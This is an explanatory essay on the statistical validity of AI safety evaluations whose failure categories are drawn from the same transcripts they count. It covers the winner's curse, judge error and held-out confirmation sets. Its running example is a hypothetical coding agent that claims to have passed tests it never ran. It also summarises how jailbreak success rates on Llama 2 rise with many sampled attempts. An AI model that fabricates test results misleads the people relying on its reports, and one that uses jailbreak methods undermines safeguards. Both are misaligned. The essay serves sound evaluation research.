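# Statistical validity of AI safety evaluations whose failure categories are defined after inspecting outputs

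## How failure categories are drawn from outputs

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for behaviour that its developers, its users or the public would not want, such as deceiving a user or continuing after an instruction to stop. Testers of ordinary software can often list the likely faults beforehand. This is harder with a large language model because it answers in free text, and when it works as an agent, using tools over many steps, one run can fill thousands of lines. Evaluators therefore often read the outputs first, name the kinds of failure they find, and count how often each occurs, frequently in the same outputs that suggested the names. Percentages calculated from those same outputs violate an assumption of the standard statistical formulas, which is that the question was chosen before the data were examined.

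Evaluators typically start by preparing scenarios, which are prompts or test situations. They run the model on each one, often several times because its replies vary, and keep a full record of each run, called a transcript or output. People read the transcripts, note whatever looks wrong, and group their notes into failure categories. A failure category is a named kind of undesired behaviour that a transcript either shows or does not show, and the full set of categories is called a taxonomy. The evaluators then write a codebook, the rules for deciding which category a transcript belongs to. A judge applies the codebook to the transcripts. The judge may be a person but is increasingly another language model working from a prompt. Finally, the evaluators publish the rate at which each kind of failure occurred.

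In a hypothetical evaluation of a coding agent, evaluators run 200 scenarios five times each, producing 1,000 transcripts. They read them all, name 20 failure categories, and have a judge count each one in the same 1,000 transcripts. The most frequent failure, found in 60 transcripts, is claiming to have passed tests that the agent never ran. The evaluators report as their headline result that the agent fabricates test results in 6% of runs.

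### Four claims from one set of transcripts

The evaluators might now make four claims, which people often make together though each needs different evidence. The first is that the agent has fabricated test results, and the second is that it does so in about 6% of runs. The third is a comparison, either that fabrication is a worse problem than the other 19 failures or that this agent is worse than a rival. The fourth, which they might state or let readers assume, is that nothing else important goes wrong.

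One transcript, read correctly, is enough to establish that a failure occurred. If an agent reported a test run that never took place, that is a failure whether the evaluators were looking for it or defined the category after seeing it. Much red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave, aims only to establish that failures occur, so defining the categories afterward does not invalidate its findings.

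The 6% figure is supposed to estimate a rate beyond the collected transcripts. The quantity that a reported number is supposed to estimate is called the estimand. Here, it could be the rate at which the agent would fabricate results if the same 200 scenarios were rerun indefinitely, the rate across all coding tasks of that sort, or the rate in customers' daily use. These are different quantities, and "6% of runs" does not specify which one the evaluators mean.

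Evaluators usually put a confidence interval around an estimate. This is a range computed by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would contain the estimand a stated share of the time, normally 95%. For 60 cases in 1,000 runs, the textbook method gives about 4.5% to 7.5%. It treats the runs as independent, which tends to make the interval too narrow because five runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If all five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the evaluators would effectively have 200 observations, and the interval would widen to 2.7% to 9.3%.

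Bias is the amount by which a procedure misses the estimand on average across imagined repetitions. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased even if its readings are consistent. The usual interval accounts for scatter but not for bias.

If the team repeated the coding evaluation, it would read 1,000 new transcripts, perhaps name somewhat different categories, and put the largest one in the headline. The team created the category of fabricated test results because these transcripts happened to show it, drew its boundaries around the cases in them, and put it in the headline because it had the highest count, partly by chance. The formula for the interval ignores these choices because it assumes that the category was fixed from the start. Picking the highest count pushes the reported rate upward, by an amount that depends on the numbers of categories and transcripts.

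Comparisons have the same problem and some additional ones. Suppose the evaluators run a rival agent on the same scenarios and apply the same codebook. All 20 categories came from the first agent's transcripts, so a failure peculiar to the rival has no category, and the rival may appear to fail less often than it does. Ranking a single agent's failure categories is also unreliable, because the order depends on how finely the evaluators divide the failures. If they split "reports tests it never ran" into one category for invented output and another for a bare statement that all tests pass, a different failure may move to the top of the list even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

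The claim that no other kinds of failure occur is the most vulnerable. The 20 categories cover only failures that occurred in the 1,000 runs and that the readers noticed. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 runs will most likely be missing from the transcripts.

### Why the categories cannot all come first

Writing the whole codebook before running the model fails. The best-known account of why is in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write pass-or-fail checks for a model's outputs, and watched nine industry practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check how well GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned what those criteria were by grading. Shankar and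 colleagues named this criteria drift.

Drift occurred both when participants added criteria for kinds of bad output they had not anticipated and when they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun but, after seeing how the outputs varied, wanted to require this only of most entities. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to work out whether that broke the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Some participants changed grades they had already given.

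Loosening a criterion from "every" to "most" turns some failures into passes, and adding a criterion turns some passes into failures, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. A reader who sees only the final codebook and its rates cannot tell how often either happened.

Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would solve the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they reviewed. They compared the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they notice common mistakes. One short session with nine volunteers is enough to show that criteria drift happens, but not to estimate how much would occur in a professional safety team. A later study, *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), provides some support. Its 12 practitioners worked on scoring tasks such as triaging patients and screening job candidates. They also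 developed their criteria gradually as they read, and one questioned whether the list would ever be exhaustive. The two papers share three authors, so the later study is not fully independent evidence.

### Learning, or fitting the batch

Evaluators who revise their criteria as they read outputs, which is known as criteria drift, may be learning what they cared about all along. If so, the revised codebook should work equally well on outputs nobody has read yet. But they may also be fitting their criteria to the peculiarities of one batch, much as a machine-learning model can overfit its training data.

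In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for answers to nutrition or algebra questions. All of them wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three outputs.

Some of the revisions look like learning. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after an output had recommended them. The same dietitian's criteria also excluded ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the objection to such diets was hardly new, and the output only added two examples. Other revisions look more like fitting the criteria to the outputs. After one output began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote a criterion requiring the answer to give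 that verdict right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable when working from the prompts, but wrote an average of 4.2 after reading the outputs.

The study cannot separate the two explanations, because all participants in a field saw the same three outputs for each scenario and nobody then tried the revised criteria on a fourth. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output and revisit them afterwards. That seems right, but only partly solves the problem. Their dietitians wrote precise rules in advance, including thresholds for sugar and fibre, so evaluators can fix some categories beforehand. This is harder in safety work, where the failures most worth finding are often the ones nobody predicted.

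After reading the outputs, the language models in the study mostly wrote criteria describing what was already there. Unlike the experts, they did not add criteria for missing or mistaken content. These were 2024 models given deliberately simple prompts, and newer ones may do better. This result is still a reason for caution when a model reads the transcripts and proposes the categories.

### A published pipeline: the MAST taxonomy

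*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole sequence, from reading outputs to publishing percentages. It studies multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. In one of these systems, ChatDev, the agents play the different roles in a software company. The resulting taxonomy is called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

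The team collected about 150 transcripts, which they call traces, from five such systems working on programming, mathematics and app-based tasks. Expert annotators read them using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers develop concepts from the material instead of starting from hypotheses. They labelled each failure, compared new labels with old ones, and continued until further traces revealed nothing new. This took each annotator more than 20 hours. Three annotators then added, merged, split and deleted categories until they could apply them consistently. The process produced 14 failure modes, including repeating a completed step, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. OpenAI's o1 model, given the definitions and some examples, served as the judge.

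In the April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the traces that produced the failure categories also counted toward the published rates. The judge labelled the remainder of a collection of just over 200 traces, and the percentages describe the whole collection, so roughly three-quarters of the traces behind them had also been used to build the taxonomy. The abstract of the later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives 150 traces for building the taxonomy and more than 1,600 annotated in all. The 150 seem to be counted in the rates again, because the data breakdown includes 30 traces from each of the same five systems, which matches the building set, although the paper does not state this. They would make up about 9% of the total, which limits the distortion from using them twice. If a failure appeared in 20% of the building traces and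 10% of the others, the pooled figure would be about 10.9%.

Cemri and colleagues acknowledged the danger of testing on training data. After revising the definitions, they checked agreement between annotators on traces they had not used for the revision. They also kept two other systems out of the building stage to see whether the categories would carry over. These precautions make the evidence that people can apply the taxonomy more reliable, but not the percentages, which pool traces used to develop the taxonomy with new ones.

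Interpreting the percentages also requires knowing the estimand, which here is each category's share of all recorded failures. The 14 figures in the April version add up to 100. Step repetition is the most common category at 17.14%, but this doesn't mean that agents repeat steps in 17% of runs. If a system's other faults were fixed, its share of step repetition would rise even if it repeated steps just as often as before. The counts also don't support a ranking of the systems, and Cemri and colleagues warn against one because the systems worked on different tasks.

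The MAST team does not claim that its taxonomy covers every failure. The team deliberately removed inefficiency from it to keep the focus on whether agents complete their tasks correctly. In one trace, for example, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, one song at a time, when a single request could have returned them all.

Researchers found other gaps only when they looked at another kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep private information from one another, whereas the agents in the systems used to develop MAST share a workspace. Some failures in the new setting have no counterpart in MAST because they require separate parties or private information. Three MAST modes do not arise when each agent holds its own context, including step repetition, the most frequent failure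 in the April count.

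## How far off the reported rates are

The coding team's headline failure, fabricated test results in 6% of runs, may have ranked first among the 20 categories because it is common, because it happened to occur unusually often in this batch of transcripts, or both. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) explain in *Inference conditional on selection* that analysts are most likely to pick a candidate when its measured value happens to be unusually large, so that value tends to exceed the true one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

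### The most frequent of 20 categories

The effect is easiest to calculate in an artificial case where all the failures are equally common. Suppose that each of 20 failures occurs in 2% of runs, independently of the others, and that the team reads 100 independent transcripts. It expects to see each failure twice, but the counts will vary by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation in the observed rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n transcripts. Here that is √(0.02 × 0.98/100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

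The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. This multiplier rises slowly with the number of draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If all 20 failure categories have a true rate of 2%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest rate the team reports will therefore be 1.87 × 1.4 = 2.6 points too high on average, or 4.6%. This estimate is slightly low because counts this small are skewed, since they can't fall below zero but can run high. The binomial distribution, which is exact for counts of independent yes-or-no events, gives 5.0%.

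With 1,000 independent transcripts, the standard error falls to 0.44 points and the top category's measured rate is about 2.8%. But the coding team's 1,000 transcripts include five runs of each scenario, so they are not independent. Suppose the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the measured rate is then multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 1,000 transcripts give about as much precision as 333 independent ones. The standard error becomes 0.77 points, and the top category's measured rate becomes 2 + 1.87 × 0.77 = 3.4%.

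| Transcripts | Standard error (points) | Top category, normal formula | Top category, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent | 1.40 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 independent | 0.44 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 in groups of five, worth 333 | 0.77 | 3.4% | 3.5% |

These figures assume that all the true rates are equal, which is when chance has the most effect on which category ranks first. If fabrication truly occurred in 6% of runs and every other failure in 2%, fabrication would almost always rank first, and selecting it for that reason would barely inflate its reported rate. If all 20 failures were equally common, a top rate of 6% would suggest a true rate of about 4.7% with independent transcripts and about 4% with the correlated ones. The second-highest rate helps distinguish these cases. It would be around 5.5% if the true rates were equal, so a second-highest rate of 2.5% is good evidence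 that the top category really is more common than the others.

Confidence intervals are distorted in the same way. With 20 equally common failures, the usual 95% interval around the top one would contain its true rate only about 60% of the time (0.975 to the 20th power). Neufeld and colleagues simulated the problem with 90% intervals. When no candidate was truly better than the rest, the winner's interval contained the true value in 0.85% of the simulated data sets. This rose to 77.9% with a medium-sized real difference and 88.8% with a strong one, close to the intended 90%.

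Nobody seems to have measured the winner's curse for failure categories, but researchers have measured it for other things picked by score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top entries' scores on 14 AI benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders among 173 entries scored 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. As a check, the researchers picked each benchmark's leader on half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The leaders' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Xu and colleagues also prove that, among closely matched entries, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, as in the calculation above.

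The error is much larger with small samples. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping the best of four rewrites whenever it scored higher than the current version. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when selection used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. If the gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 16 times as many items should make it four times smaller, which is roughly what happened, although these loops also reused the same items in every round.

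That reuse matters for evaluators who count failures, adjust a category and count again. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways a system that tests changes to itself can reach a wrong result: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and shaping new candidates around earlier results on the same data. In the paper's experiments with existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The 20-category calculation accounts only for the first of these problems, so a team that also revised its codebook in response to the counts should expect a larger error.

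### A bound that covers any way of choosing

Evaluators rarely follow a rule as simple as "report the highest count". They browse, discuss and change their minds, which nobody can write as a formula. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, found a limit on the bias that holds even without such a formula. The limit depends on mutual information (I), which measures how closely the choice of what to report depends on the measured rates, including their noise. I is zero if the evaluators chose the category in advance, and at most the natural logarithm of m if they chose among m categories.

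For a rate averaged over n independent transcripts, the expected bias is at most σ√(2I/n), where σ measures how widely a single observation can vary. If each observation lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so the limit is √(I/(2n)). With 20 categories, I is at most ln 20, or about 3.0, and with 1,000 transcripts the limit is √(3.0/2,000) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) applies the same kind of bound to machine learning, where the choice is among trained models.

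The limit of 3.9 points is more than four times the 0.8 or 0.9 points in the worked example, for two reasons. First, it has to hold for failures of any frequency, including those that occur in half of all runs, where the outcome of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5. At a rate of 2%, the standard deviation is only 0.14, which accounts for a factor of about 3.6. Second, the bound in effect uses a multiplier of √(2 ln 20), or 2.45, instead of 1.87, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. Hu and Tang point out that this expression is accurate only for large numbers of candidates; for four, it gives 1.67 when the true value is 1.03. Subtracting 3.9 points from a headline rate would therefore usually overcorrect it.

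In another respect the figure is too optimistic, because using ln 20 assumes that the 20 categories existed before anyone read a transcript and that the team only chose among them. Russo and Zou's m counts every analysis that the analyst might have reported if the data had come out differently. If the evaluators could have ended up with any of 1,000 categories, the limit rises to 5.9 points, and for a million it is 8.3. The limit also rises if the five runs of each scenario are correlated. If nothing is assumed about how similar those runs are, the safe course is to treat the 200 scenario averages as the data, which gives a limit of 8.7 points for 20 categories. That is larger than a reported rate of 6%, so it doesn't help in judging that rate.

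The bound is more useful as a guide to which choices bias the reported rates. It depends only on how closely the choice is related to the noise in the measured rates, so evaluators can explore the data heavily without much bias if they choose what to report on other grounds. Suppose a panel ranks the 20 definitions by severity without seeing the counts, and the team reports the most severe one in the headline. For failures common enough to appear in any batch of this size, the choice would reveal almost nothing about the noise, and the rate would need little or no correction for selection.

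### Which way each number errs

The reported rate for the category ranked first is usually too high, and the rate for the category ranked last is usually too low for the same reason. Xu and colleagues call this rank-induced bias. In the example with 1,000 independent transcripts, the observed rates of the 20 equally common failures would on average run from about 2.9% down to about 1.2%, so a reader would think the first was more than twice as common as the last. The same effect inflates failure rates on scenarios that a team kept because a model had failed them.

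The total failure rate can instead be too low, because some kinds of failure will not occur in the batch at all. This causes no bias if readers notice every failure and count even those that occur once, since the rare kinds that do appear are overcounted by enough to compensate. But readers often want a second example before they name a category. Suppose there are 50 rare kinds of failure, each occurring once in 5,000 runs on average. A batch of 1,000 runs will contain about ten of these failures, spread over about nine kinds, most of which appear only once. A team that requires two examples of a kind will count about two of the ten failures. A team that names all nine kinds and then applies its codebook to 1,000 fresh transcripts will also catch about two in ten, because most of the failures there will be of kinds it has never seen.

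Redrawing a category's boundary can raise or lower its rate. If the coding team also counts "the tests should pass" as a fabricated result, and this adds ten transcripts to the category, the rate goes from 6% to 7%. If the team excuses agents that correct themselves later, the rate falls. A boundary drawn tightly around the cases at hand captures all of them but misses variants that appear in later runs, so the rate is higher in the original transcripts than it would be in new ones coded with the same codebook.

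Errors by the judge can also raise or lower the reported rate, depending on how common the failure is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the expected reported rate as the share of real cases that the judge catches times the true rate, plus the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags times one minus the true rate. A judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts would turn a true rate of 2% into 2.8%. This increase of about 0.8 percentage points is as large as the winner's curse in 1,000 independent transcripts, and collecting more transcripts does not reduce it. If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would report 45.5%.

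Comparisons between systems are especially vulnerable to judge error. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each misbehave half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected reported rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system's outputs.

### Repeated attempts

That paper is mainly about the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a tester gets a model to comply. Red-teamers use this rate to compare models and attack methods, and it depends heavily on how many attempts count as one attack.

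Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which had reported success rates of 89% for a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model and 31% for an established one. The established method tuned a string of characters to append to each request, and the testers took a single response. The new method varied the settings that control randomness in the model's replies, taking eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. An automatic scorer picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it was harmful. In effect, the attack succeeded if any of the 392 tries did. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

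The comparison fails even if both percentages are calculated correctly, because they estimate different quantities. An attacker who can try 392 times has a 98% chance of success, and a safety team may well want to know that, but it doesn't show that the new method is better than the old one. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings. They also sent each of another study's 160 requests, unchanged, to the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model 50 times at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 specialised attacks in the other study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

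Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether much of the 89% came from selection, and whether the rate would be higher still if one judge both picked the best response and scored it. Using the separate scorer to pick lowered the success rate only modestly, and the number of tries had a much larger effect. This is weak reassurance about selection by a judge, because Huang and colleagues had trained the scorer in the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source, so the two probably share many of their mistakes.

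Those mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as real successes do. Suppose that a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. With 392 responses per request, the judge will flag at least one response for 98% of requests. Real judges' errors are less random, so the figure would be lower, but a false-positive rate that looks negligible for single responses can account for most of a best-of-many score.

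The coding team's five runs per scenario raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If fabrication occurs in 6% of runs and the runs are independent, it will occur at least once in about 27% of scenarios. If all five runs of a scenario always have the same outcome, it will occur in only 6% of scenarios. A team could truthfully report either the rate per run or the rate per scenario, so comparing one team's per-run rate with another's per-scenario rate would not show which team's agent fabricates more often.

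### Does using data twice inflate error rates?

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) disputes the idea that reusing data makes statistical tests unreliable. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, such as concluding that a failure rate exceeds a permitted 2% when it does not. If researchers run k independent tests, each with a 5% risk of this error, and treat a positive result on any of them as sufficient, their overall risk of a Type I error is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% for three tests and 64% for 20.

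Rubin accepts this arithmetic but argues that k should count only the tests the reported claim depends on. A researcher who looks through 100 correlations and reports the largest is normally making a claim about that one pair of variables, not all 100. On this view k is 1 and the risk is still 5%, however many other correlations the researcher looked at and didn't report. Rubin compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows an eight, where the chance of an eight on the last roll was still one in 20.

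Some claims in a safety evaluation need no correction for multiple comparisons. One is the claim that a failure has occurred at all. A set of 20 separate rates also needs no correction if the team fixed the categories beforehand and publishes all the rates with equal prominence. Each interval then has its own 5% risk of missing the true rate, so readers should expect about one of the 20 to miss. Rubin agrees that a correction is necessary when any one of several results would justify the conclusion. A team that will declare an agent unsafe if at least one of 20 failure rates exceeds the limit should therefore test each at 0.25% instead of 5%.

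The objection doesn't show that a selected rate is accurate. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who tests for a difference between men and women in several European countries and reports only France. Rubin says that this may bias claims about Europe but not claims about France. But if the researcher chose France because the difference was largest there, the estimate for France is probably too high.

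Every interval in Neufeld and colleagues' simulations concerns only the candidate that was picked, yet the usual intervals can still miss the true value. In one simulation, one candidate was truly better than the rest by four standard errors. The usual 90% interval contained its true value 93.6% of the time when it came top, but when another candidate came top by luck, the interval for that candidate never contained the true value.

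Part of the dispute is about which hypothetical repetitions of a study should count. Rubin considers repeating the reported test on new samples, always with the same hypothesis, while critics consider repeating the whole process, including the search for something to report. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach but not in the Formal Inference Approach* (2026) concedes in its title that inflation occurs under one approach. Someone deciding whether to trust published headline rates needs to know how often such rates are wrong, and that depends on the whole process.

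Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead, but attributes the harm to theoretical errors, in which people misinterpret a result that may be statistically sound. A badly drawn category fits that description, but the winner's curse doesn't, because it comes from random sampling, affects even perfectly defined categories and shrinks as transcripts accumulate. Rubin also accepts that it is circular to use the same result both to suggest a hypothesis and as further support for it. The coding team comes close to this if it creates a category because of 60 transcripts and then cites the same 60 as independent confirmation that the problem is common.

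## Splitting outputs between finding and counting

Evaluators can avoid the winner's curse, and the bias from fitting a codebook to its own batch, by counting failures in transcripts that played no part in defining them. They set some transcripts aside before reading any. The transcripts they read to invent categories are the discovery set, and those they keep unread until the codebook is final are the confirmation set. The coding team could proceed like this:

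1. Divide the material at random. The team assigns 100 of its 200 scenarios, with all five runs of each, to the discovery set and the rest to the confirmation set, so each has 500 transcripts. It records the random seed, the number that determines the draw.
2. Read only the discovery set. Here the team can name, merge and drop categories as often as it likes, and adjust the judge's prompt.
3. Freeze the codebook, including the definitions, the judge's prompt, the version of the judge model and the choice of headline category.
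4. Run the judge on the confirmation set once.
5. Report the rates from both sets.

Suppose the judge finds fabricated test results in 32 of the 500 discovery transcripts (6.4%) and 23 of the 500 confirmation transcripts (4.6%). The estimate is the confirmation rate, 4.6%, and the ordinary confidence interval around it is valid if it allows for the repeated runs. Reporting the 6.4% as well shows readers how far the rate moved. A gap of 1.8 points in one category is weak evidence of inflation, because two halves of this size typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance. If the rates fell in most of the 20 categories, the discovery counts were probably inflated.

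The team has to choose the headline category from the discovery counts. If it chose the top-ranked category in the confirmation set instead, the winner's curse would again inflate the reported rate. For example, if 20 types of failure each occur in 2% of runs, the highest rate observed in 500 independent transcripts would average more than 3%.

Freezing definitions is more convincing if outsiders can verify it. Zhu and Pu (2026) used content hashes to freeze the definitions in *TelemetrySuffBench*, a benchmark for tracing an agent's failure to the step that caused it. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

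### Why a learned codebook links the outputs

Social scientists have the same problem when they sort survey answers or letters into categories. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) describe a codebook as a function, g, that turns each document into a simple measurement. The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. This assumption fails when researchers learn g from the documents they are analysing, even if the participants never influenced one another.

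Their example has four people, two of whom receive a treatment before all four write a short text. Persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 would write about polarisation if treated and immigration if not. If persons 1 and 2 receive the treatment, the texts cover only morals and immigration, so the codebook has two categories. If persons 1 and 3 receive it, all four topics appear and the codebook has four. Person 1 writes about morals in both cases, but the researchers measure that text differently because the other people's treatment assignments changed. Since each random assignment can produce different categories, there is no single quantity to estimate, and bias is undefined. In the paper's preprint, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) called this dependence on other people's assignments an analyst-induced violation of the assumption.

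In the coding team's evaluation, the randomness comes from the agent's replies. If a dozen transcripts had come out differently, the readers might have classified "the tests should pass" as overconfidence instead of fabrication, which would have changed the labels on other transcripts that stayed the same. The confidence interval formula assumes that the 1,000 labels are independent, but here a label can depend on other transcripts in the sample. When the codebook comes from a separate set of transcripts, each confirmation label depends only on its own transcript and rules that were already fixed.

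Egami and colleagues also warn of overfitting, which can mislead even honest researchers. Text can be categorised in far more ways than an ordinary variable. People are also good at justifying a pattern after they have seen it, so checking that the categories look sensible is not enough to rule out overfitting.

Their procedure is to split the documents, discover g, validate it on the discovery documents, apply it to the rest, and then check that it still fits. They advise keeping the confirmation documents out of every earlier step, including preprocessing, and suggest that a third party such as a survey firm could hold them. Researchers should settle the labels, example documents and analysis plan before opening the confirmation set. Afterwards they should read some of the confirmation documents to see whether the labels describe them, but they may no longer change anything.

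The confirmation set has to represent the population of interest, while the discovery set can include other documents if they are similar enough to help. A safety team could therefore add transcripts from deliberate attacks to its discovery set, then count failures only in transcripts from ordinary use.

A comparison between two groups of outputs can be biased if the failure categories were defined from only one of them. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates in which the agents reached a wrong answer, then applied it to 500 debates that ended correctly. Agents kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Because the categories came only from failed debates, the difference may be exaggerated, although probably not enough to explain a gap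 that large. A team comparing two agents can avoid the problem by putting transcripts from both in the discovery set and counting failures in fresh transcripts from both.

Egami and colleagues concede that splitting leaves each stage with only part of the data, and that researchers must choose the size of each part before they know what they will be measuring. They also concede that the codebook depends on which documents fell into the discovery set. They reply that two teams studying the same material often notice different things anyway, and that two measures of employment, for example, would probably agree because the underlying facts are the same. That reply is less reassuring for failure categories, because the transcripts don't determine whether invented test output and an unsupported "all tests pass" are one kind of failure or two. A split gives an accurate rate for the category as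 the codebook defines it, but doesn't show that another team would have defined the same category.

### Splitting by scenario

The team should assign whole scenarios to one set or the other because runs of the same scenario resemble each other. If it assigned transcripts individually, each with an even chance of going to either set, all five runs of a scenario would end up in the same set only one time in 16, so about 188 of the 200 scenarios would appear in both sets.

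Suppose a broken test suite in one scenario leads the agent to invent results in all five runs. If runs are assigned individually, the readers might see three of these in the discovery set, create a category, and then "confirm" it with the other two. If all five runs go to the discovery set together, the category has five cases there and none from that scenario in the confirmation set.

Evaluators can often generate new transcripts for the cost of the computing. They can then read all 1,000 existing transcripts, without holding any out, and collect a separate confirmation set afterward. If they rerun the old scenarios, they can estimate how often the agent fabricates results on those 200 tasks, which is what a team needs if it uses them as a fixed test suite. To estimate how often the agent does so on tasks of that kind, they can run new scenarios instead.

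For the wider question, rerunning the old scenarios removes only a small part of the error. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, five-sixths of the variance in the measured rate comes from which scenarios the team wrote, and one-sixth from differences between runs of the same scenario. If fabrication ranked first because the team had written a few unusually provocative tasks, it would probably rank first again on the same tasks.

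New scenarios help only if they come from the same source as the old ones. A writer who has just read 60 cases of fabrication may unintentionally produce tasks that encourage it. Writing all the scenarios before anyone reads a transcript, or generating them by a fixed procedure, avoids this. Zhu and Pu retested their main findings on new tasks from the program that generated the originals, and limited their conclusion to that family of tasks.

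### How much to read and how much to count

Counting failures in only half of the 1,000 transcripts widens the confidence interval by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If the runs are independent, the interval around a 6% rate goes from 4.5–7.5% to 3.9–8.1%. The team can then read the other 500 transcripts to find failures. A failure that occurs in 0.5% of runs has a 92% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) of appearing in them at least once.

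| Discovery / confirmation transcripts | Chance that a 0.5% failure appears in the discovery set | 95% margin around a 6% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 39% | ±1.6 points |
| 250 / 750 | 71% | ±1.7 points |
| 500 / 500 | 92% | ±2.1 points |
| 850 / 150 | 99% | ±3.8 points |

Increasing the discovery set from 100 transcripts to 500 more than doubles the chance of seeing the rare failure and widens the margin of error by about a third. Going from 500 to 850 raises that chance by only seven percentage points and nearly doubles the margin of error. An even split is therefore reasonable for an evaluation of this size, and it is also the default that Egami and colleagues recommend.

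Correlation between runs of the same scenario makes it harder both to find rare failures and to estimate failure rates. If all five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, 500 transcripts from 100 scenarios would have only a 39% chance of including a failure that occurs in 0.5% of outputs. The 95% confidence interval around an observed 6% rate would run from 1.3% to 10.7%. Using more scenarios with fewer runs of each would give more information from the same number of transcripts.

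A rare failure may appear in the discovery set but not in the confirmation set. A failure that occurs in 0.5% of transcripts has about a 1 in 12 chance of being absent from 500 independent confirmation transcripts. The discovery transcript still proves that the failure can occur, so the team should report that transcript along with the confirmation count of zero.

The number of transcripts matters more than the ratio in which they are split. Egami and colleagues used only 10% of 113,424 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for discovery, but that was still about 11,000 documents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that about 100 traces are enough to build a taxonomy but not to estimate how often rare failures occur.

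Pitre and colleagues measured how quickly reading more traces reveals new categories. They recovered 80.8% of their detailed labels from 50 traces, 91.9% from 200, and 95.4% from 500. Other teams should expect slower progress, because all these traces came from failed debates and most contained several errors. The coding team, by contrast, may have to read 15 or 20 transcripts to find one case of its most common failure.

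When a language model does the counting, reading outputs to find failure categories also takes more staff time than counting failures does. A team with many transcripts can read as many as its people have time for and leave the rest for the model to count.

In one setting, it is better to hold out much less of the data for confirmation. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, starts with a tool that marks each text for the presence or absence of thousands of concepts. The concepts don't depend on the texts under study, because the tool was trained on other data. They also have no names, so a language model reads texts in which a concept is strongly present and writes a description such as "discussion of politics". Another model then uses the description to predict which held-out texts contain the concept. Carlson suggests holding out about 15% of the texts for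 this check, and held out 10% to 20% in the paper's applications.

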